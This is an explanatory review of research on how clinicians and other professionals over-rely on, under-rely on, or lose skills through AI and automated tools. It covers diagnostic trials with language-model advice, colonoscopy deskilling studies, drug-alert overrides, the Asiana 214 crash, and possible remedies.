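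A wrong flag is easier to catch than a missed cancer because it gives the reviewer a specific nodule to check. In the invented thyroid clinic, two in three flagged nodules were benign, so a doctor would soon learn to be sceptical of flags. The 10 cancers the tool missed were among 730 unflagged nodules, and a doctor looking for them would find, on average, one for every 73 nodules re-examined.

An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Radiologists reading mammograms looked only briefly at the AI's false marks but were still good at dismissing them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Mammograms that the AI leaves unmarked may be more dangerous, because a clean result can lead radiologists to search less thoroughly than they normally would.

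### Why reviewers stop checking

People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever usually works. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants searched images for a target letter while a mock AI drew boxes around likely ones. As the boxes became more accurate, participants answered faster and made fewer mistakes overall. They also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they no longer read the letter. When the AI was poor, participants who realised this searched the whole image and found more of the target letters it had missed. Those who overrated it did much worse on the same images.

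Results can therefore be better on average even when reviewers are complacent. Complacency does harm in the few cases where the AI is wrong, the only cases where a reviewer could have improved on its advice.

Anchoring is a different problem because it can mislead a reviewer who is paying full attention. A doctor who already has an answer tends to look for features that fit it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this may be worse with software than with colleagues, because doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while the software's advice can appear before they have started. This is a reason to consider whether doctors should form their own opinion before seeing the advice.

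A third difficulty, which affects even alert reviewers with no answer in mind, is that people miss rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the *low prevalence effect*, and *The message matters*, a study of computer-aided cancer detection, cites ten laboratory studies that found it. The most relevant test, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), took place in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study.

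The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven were plainly visible. False alarms were slightly less common at work (20% against 27%), though the difference could be chance. This fits the usual explanation that people looking for something rare give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report it.

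A work setting differs from a test session in other ways, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect in a task that seems to have been fairly easy.

Evans and colleagues measured missed cancers, not missed AI errors, but a doctor reviewing an AI that errs in 1% of cases is also looking for something rare. If the effect also applies to AI errors, reviewers would catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves, while the break-even ratio rises. Reviewers would probably also overturn fewer right answers, which would partly offset this. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, the radiologist Paul Yi says that looking for the rare wrong call among mostly right ones "requires a whole mental rewiring".

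### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

A well-known example from outside medicine is a Boeing 777's approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013, during which nobody was watching the aircraft's speed. Visibility was good, but the aircraft was too high. The pilot at the controls chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, and the aircraft began to climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains speed, into a mode that did not.

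None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. The speed kept dropping, and the crew became aware of it only at about 200 feet. They did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. In medical terms, this was an omission error. The airspeed was displayed throughout, but the pilots expected the automation to maintain it.

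Besides inattention, the board found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automatic systems inadequately, which made confusion about modes more likely. A hospital could have a similar problem with a prescribing tool that stops checking for interactions whenever it can't read a patient's drug list, and shows this only by turning an icon grey. Making the tool's status obvious would help more than telling doctors to be more careful.

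### The trial in Pakistan and the reply to it

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who know that AI makes mistakes still follow its incorrect advice. They ran the randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

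Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the error-free group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That figure includes doctors who never saw the errors, because using the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

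Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect, whatever its source. A doctor given a false laboratory result or a confidently worded but mistaken referral letter would also do worse. The trial can't rule this out, because every wrong recommendation in it came from an AI.

To test whether doctors over-rely on AI in particular, a trial would need a group that receives the same wrong recommendations but believes they come from an experienced colleague. If that group does as badly as the group told the advice comes from AI, the problem is wrong advice in general. If it does better, doctors are trusting AI more than they would a person. The trial would also need a group that gets no advice, to show whether wrong advice makes doctors perform worse than they would alone or merely fails to help them.

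Gaube and colleagues tested whether labelling advice as coming from an AI changes how doctors use it. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but were no less likely to follow it.

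That supports the reply, although a later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, complicates it a little. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, and doctors were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Neither experiment used a chatbot, whose fluent and specific arguments may be more persuasive than a short note.

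Gaube's experiment had no group without advice, so it could not test whether wrong advice leads to worse decisions than no advice. The only evidence on this is indirect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

The reply is probably right about the psychology, but it does little to reassure a hospital. A faulty AI can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads a doctor about one patient, and usually only after the doctor has asked. The reply does affect the choice of remedy, because if doctors follow wrong advice from any source, teaching them to be suspicious of AI in particular may do less than giving them a way to check the advice.

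### Which doctors resist wrong advice

The clearest difference between doctors is how well they know the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports another simulation, in which 20 trainee radiologists were given written breast cases with a stated cancer risk that was either right or badly wrong.

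| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI underestimated the risk in a case of cancer, early trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was right.

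Advanced trainees held firm while very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time, probably because the tests differed. The wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and came with a written report that described the finding, so someone who knew the subject could see the contradiction. Dratsch's readers had to judge the images themselves, after a run of correct suggestions. Experience seems to protect doctors when they have clear evidence that the AI is wrong, and to help much less when the evidence is ambiguous.

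Even doctors with similar training vary widely in how often wrong advice misleads them. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted which doctors would be misled. Each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases, so some of this variation is luck.

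Doctors sometimes resist bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in an experiment, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It doesn't show how often they caught the chatbot's mistakes, because doctors who ignored it altogether would have produced the same result.

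### Contrary outcomes do not correct the trust

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a bad tool after seeing what happens to their patients. In two online experiments with 223 doctors in total, each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless. After every decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

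In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, whatever their label. The drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
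|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Doctors followed the labels in both experiments, which limited the evidence they saw. With the working drug, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving three untreated patients for comparison, too few to learn much. Having too few comparison patients is a weaker explanation for how doctors judged the useless drug. The average doctor treated about 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered at about the same rate, but doctors still judged the drug moderately effective.

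Vinas and colleagues asked doctors about their attitudes to AI in the first experiment. Neither a doctor's general opinion of AI nor their rating of this one predicted how they treated patients. The radiologists in Gaube's study also followed advice they rated poorly. A survey of how much staff trust a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they rely on it too much.

The task was artificial. The doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and the researchers took participants' word that they were doctors. No comparison group received the labels from a person. Doctors in a real clinic know much more about each patient, but they get feedback more slowly and often not at all. If 60 immediate results did not correct the doctors' trust, scattered feedback over several months probably won't either, unless someone collects it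 and shows it to them.

### Comparing the remedies

Warnings tied to the individual case have the best evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the trial in Pakistan. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also received a "nudge" consisting of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case with a coloured traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

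A warning can also lead people to reject good advice. The trial's abstract reports a single score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Any loss on the three cases with sound advice must have been smaller than the gain on the three with flawed advice, but a warning could still do more harm than good when an AI is wrong less than half the time.

Suppose the nudge raised scores by 20 points on flawed cases and lowered them by 5 points on sound ones. The average gain in the trial would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what Qazi and colleagues observed. In a clinic where 5% of the advice is wrong, the same nudge would lower the average score by nearly 4 points. If the trial's average gain instead came entirely from flawed cases, with no change on sound ones, the clinic would gain about 0.8 points. A hospital needs separate results for flawed and sound cases to judge whether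 such a nudge is worthwhile.

Errors were also easier for the traffic light to flag in the trial than they would be in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason to expect other models to make the same ones. In practice, models often make the same errors, as in the eight cases that all five AI systems in Nkansah's study got wrong. A light based on their agreement might well have been green in those cases. The nudge is better understood as a cheap second opinion than as a way of making doctors think harder, and its value depends on how independent that opinion is.

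A pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also gives some support to two changes in how software presents its results. Wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area. The box also improved their performance when the AI was right, whereas the nudge trial leaves it in doubt whether one change can do both. Wrong results also did less harm when radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI's opinion rather than keep it in the patient's file. Perhaps they felt freer to disagree if nobody could hold it against them later. But if the hospital deleted the results, it could no longer check how often the AI and the radiologist had been right.

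Forced reflection means making people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by having them decide first or wait for the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs with ordinary explanations in an online experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design forced them to think, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were not clinicians and had no patients waiting. A doctor who faces a compulsory pause 50 times a day may soon click through it without thinking.

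It is unclear how much training helps, because every doctor in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour course and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course did not prevent the harm from wrong advice, but it may have reduced it considerably. The studies of experience suggest that skill at the task matters more than knowledge of AI, though the experienced doctors also differed from the beginners in other ways.

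Gaube and colleagues propose more specific training, in which doctors work through selected cases that show where a particular tool is strong and where it fails. The letter-search experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since people who recognised how poor the AI was searched more carefully. Planted errors could serve the same purpose after training.

There is good reason to think that lowering the workload would reduce over-reliance, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In a laboratory experiment from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people run several computer tasks at once, one of which was to watch an automated system for failures. They missed many of the failures, while people who had only the automated system to watch did much better. Biro and colleagues name burnout and workload among the possible reasons why doctors sent flawed messages, but their simulation did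 not vary either factor. Lowering the workload also matters in practice because warnings and courses will not help a pharmacist whose queue leaves too little time for a proper check.

On this evidence, a hospital should start with changes that make errors easier to see, such as marking the exact spot on the image, and should test case-specific warnings on its own mix of right and wrong AI advice. General reminders that AI can make mistakes are the least promising remedy, because they apply equally to every case and so don't help a doctor decide which ones to check.

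### Ignoring good advice

Doctors also reject correct advice, and the same doctor can make both kinds of mistake. If an AI were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor accepted 80% of its answers without being able to tell right from wrong, the doctor would accept 40 of the 50 errors and reject 190 correct answers. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarising research on automated diagnosis, reports that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. Under-reliance can therefore grow as AI improves, even while doctors miss most of the remaining errors.

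The longest experience of how clinicians respond to computer advice comes from drug alerts, which warn prescribers about interactions, allergies or doses. Most follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A common explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people stop reading warnings because they receive too many, most of them unimportant. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit.

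A high override rate may mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice or that the advice is poor. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 medication alerts in outpatient care, and judged whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Clinicians overrode 53% of all alerts, including 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. In the sample, 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones. Most of the overridden allergy alerts were not worth showing, but most of the overridden kidney alerts were right, so patients may have received doses that their kidneys could not clear.

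This suggests a different remedy for each kind of alert. The hospital can remove or narrow the allergy alerts, which would also mean fewer interruptions for doctors. The kidney alerts should stay, perhaps with the patient's latest test result and a suggested dose, so that following the advice takes less effort than dismissing it. Making every alert harder to dismiss would create extra work for doctors who are right to dismiss the allergy alerts. The German mammography software shows that a system can help radiologists while rarely interrupting them.

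In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care doctors judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a test result. Some saw the result of a urine dipstick, a familiar paper strip, and others saw the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers told them how accurate the result was, and the accuracy was the same for both. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Alert fatigue can't explain this, because the doctors were using the tool for the first time.

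Doctors who ignored the tool were not noticeably worse than those who used it. Danish records showed that their clinics used less technology, but their prescribing and other clinical measures were similar. Doctors were more likely to ignore the tool if they were sceptical of it or concerned about its lack of transparency, and more likely to use it if they recognised that it drew on more data than they had.

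The doctors who did use the AI responded to its positive predictions about as much as they should have but gave too little weight to its negative ones. A dipstick test of this type is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. Given the accuracy figures that Huang and colleagues cite for the test (a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%), a patient with a 50% chance of infection has a 66% chance after a positive result and a 25% chance after a negative one. A negative result should therefore change the doctor's mind more than a positive one. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

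The harm here came from doctors doubting the AI only when it was reassuring. General encouragement to trust the tool would not have corrected this, and might have led some doctors to over-react to positive results. They needed to learn what a negative result from this tool means, as they once had with the dipstick. The software could also calculate the new probability, 25% in this example, for the doctor.

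## Loss of skill and how to keep professionals able to work without AI

Loss of skill matters most when the AI stops or makes a mistake, because someone then has to do work they have rarely practised. This differs from over-reliance, which does harm while the AI is running. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described loss of skill in industrial plants and aircraft decades before hospitals faced it.

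Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over if it fails. But skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new operating level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

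The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm can't do that. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

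The first supervisors of an automated plant once ran it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Applied to medicine, the argument implies that experienced professionals will lose skills (deskilling) and trainees will fail to gain them (never-skilling). Most of the medical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

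*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. Once introduced, the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared the three months before the tool was introduced with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool to give doctors time to get used to it.

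| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If that fall is real, one in every 17 patients examined without AI had a missed adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The missed adenomas were probably not the most dangerous. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

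The fall was very uneven. According to the counts for each centre, detection dropped from 34.6% to 24.6% at the two centres with the highest starting rates, but only from 22.3% to 19.7% at the other two. Among the endoscopists, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually good results are often partly luck and tend to be followed by results closer to average, which could explain why the best performers fell furthest. Luck would not explain the overall fall unless the centres were chosen because they had just had an unusually good autumn. The overall result also depends heavily on one centre. Without it, the fall would be 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

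### Whether the AI caused the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

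Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this sharp rise in workload may have left doctors rushed or tired. That is possible, but the figures may exaggerate the rise because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the additional ones replaced screening examinations that it did not count.

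The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the adjustment divided patients by age only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

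Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Without them, nobody can tell whether the doctors looked less carefully or just for less time. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether every patient in the later group without AI was randomly assigned to it. Even perfect randomisation by date would only make the AI-on and AI-off days comparable, and the winter's patients could still differ from the autumn's.

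The 25.3% detection rate with AI is the most puzzling figure, because a tool that helps doctors find adenomas should have raised detection above the 28.4% they had achieved alone. One explanation is that the doctors had come to search less carefully on all days, and the AI made up for about half of the loss. Another is that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, which lowered both later rates, while the AI helped by about 3 points as usual. The three rates fit both explanations equally well. Data from a nearby centre without AI would have helped to tell them apart, since its detection rate should have fallen only if the second explanation was right.

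*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) included such a comparison group in the US health service for veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected sites that received AI tools, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not. Detection therefore does not always fall after AI is introduced, which makes local causes more plausible for the fall in Poland. The American study did not separately measure how well doctors did without the tool, so it does not show whether they lost any skill.

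The American sites with AI improved by almost 5 points relative to the control sites, where doctors had not received the tool. This weakens a further suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues, that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had already been deskilled.

Even if AI caused the decline in Poland, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was on. The remedy depends on the explanation, since doctors need practice if they have forgotten how to search properly, but a reason to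 start again if they have just stopped doing it.

In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers call it "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. That description is fair because the study is good evidence that detection fell at these centres but weak evidence that AI caused the fall.

### Studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

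| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the less experienced nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse at the end of the Norwegian trial than at the start. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is also unlikely. The odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell by 31% in Poland, whereas the confidence intervals from Norway allow for a fall of at most 21% among the less experienced doctors and 24% among the experienced ones.

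Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians, whose detection did not improve with AI, paid it little attention and never came to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

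The trial had its own weakness, because everyone went through the phases in the same order. For the less experienced group, the third phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. Less experienced doctors usually improve with time, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists in Japan through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in their colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study came from a single centre and that the researchers included developers of the AI. (The editorial also wrongly states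 that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were highly experienced.) As in Norway, the doctors in Japan might have improved over three years anyway.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers were few (31 and 16) and large enough to be seen without help, so the two groups probably differed in some unmeasured way.

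The reply is plausible, but the criticism still points to a problem with using the adenoma detection rate to measure skill. A doctor's rate could rise because they found more tiny adenomas, even as they got worse at finding dangerous growths. A hospital checking for deskilling should also count advanced growths, though collecting enough cases will take longer.

### Accountants without their software

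Accounting provides a clearer example of lost skill, after much longer use of automation. An IT services firm had used software to automate its accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment, for more than a decade before its managers decided to stop using it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

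This was a case study of one firm, and the software did not use AI. But the other explanations for the Polish result don't apply here, because the accountants struggled to know how to do the work at all. The accountants had relied on the system continuously, whereas the Polish doctors worked without AI on nearly half of their later cases.

The loss became apparent only when the firm withdrew the software. Asking staff is unlikely to reveal such a loss earlier, since people may not know what they have forgotten. In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures show how common the worry is, but they do not measure how much skill anyone has lost.

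### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The best-known experiment on learning with AI, by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, studied people learning something new, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of deskilling. Fifty-two software engineers did a coding task with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). All could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%.

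The gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors in code. These engineers would therefore have been poorly prepared to review the AI's work, the task that automation tends to leave to people. However, they took the quiz straight after a single task, so the result does not show what happens over months of training.

AI's effect on skill seems to depend heavily on how learners use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that engineers who engaged with the AI's answers learned more than those who delegated the work to it. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved performance while they used it but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised trial of 211 people, however, access to an assistant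 raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the largest gains among those who used it to explain concepts.

These comparisons between styles of use are weaker evidence than the trials' main results, because participants chose their own style. People who ask for a complete solution may already be less interested in the subject. To test the effect of style, a trial would have to assign some learners to a tool that gives only hints and others to one that gives answers.

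Supervisors can easily misjudge trainees who use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a puzzle experiment that participants' scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they later did alone. Once AI was unavailable, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but participants chose whether to ask, so AI use may not explain the difference. A medical school that assesses students only with AI available could pass some who cannot do the work themselves.

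Examinations without AI may help to identify professionals whose skills suffer because they rely on it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a pattern of practice that the study associates with AI was linked to slower growth in skill. The study did not find this link among users connected to the teams for two major international contests. It attributes the difference to the skill needed to qualify, which screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. The evidence is only a correlation, and programmers who qualify may differ from the rest in other ways.

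Medical experts disagree about when trainees should get access to AI. Ong and colleagues suggest withholding it in clinical care until trainees reach basic competence. They worry about "mis-skilling" as well as never-skilling, and want medical schools to monitor trainees' abilities over several years. For colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues instead recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they benefit most from it.

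Delaying trainees' use of AI can harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom less experienced doctors found a polyp by almost 8 percentage points. If a trainee had to do 300 colonoscopies without AI, about 23 patients might leave with a polyp of at least 5 mm that the trainee would have found with it, unless a supervisor noticed the polyp. Trainees may also need more than 300 colonoscopies to become competent. Pedersen and colleagues mention thresholds of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women for reaching an adequate detection rate.

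The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because every doctor in the Norwegian trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. The trial supports giving AI to trainees who know the basics, but does not show that complete beginners can safely start with it. In their reply, the Japanese researchers cite some encouraging evidence on early use, a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which AI during initial endoscopy training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. None of these studies compared early with late access, so the best time to introduce AI is still unknown.

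A trainee could also use AI from the start by committing to an answer on each scan or written case before seeing the AI's, then having to explain any difference. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the trainee would get immediate feedback on every case, which few supervisors have time to give. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths as the camera passes them, but a trainee could review recorded examinations in the same way.

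### Skills that can safely be lost

Losing a skill does not always harm patients. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that the Polish study shows "skill reallocation", which they compare with the effect of calculators and autopilots. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for small growths could spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding how to handle what they find.

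The Polish study does not show that this happened, because it did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel or managed what they found. In a more pessimistic second letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that endoscopists wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically, and point out that current tools do not warn a doctor who has exposed too little of the bowel or withdrawn the camera too quickly. But the first letter's general argument is sound. Doctors have stopped practising many skills that better tests made unnecessary, and requiring them to maintain every old skill would take time from patients.

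A hospital can decide which skills to keep by asking what would happen if the AI were unavailable. If a screening clinic's AI fails, the clinic can usually rebook its patients. An intensive care unit cannot postpone its decisions, so its staff need to be able to make them unaided at any time. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction between processes that operators can shut down and those that someone has to keep going, such as flying an aircraft.

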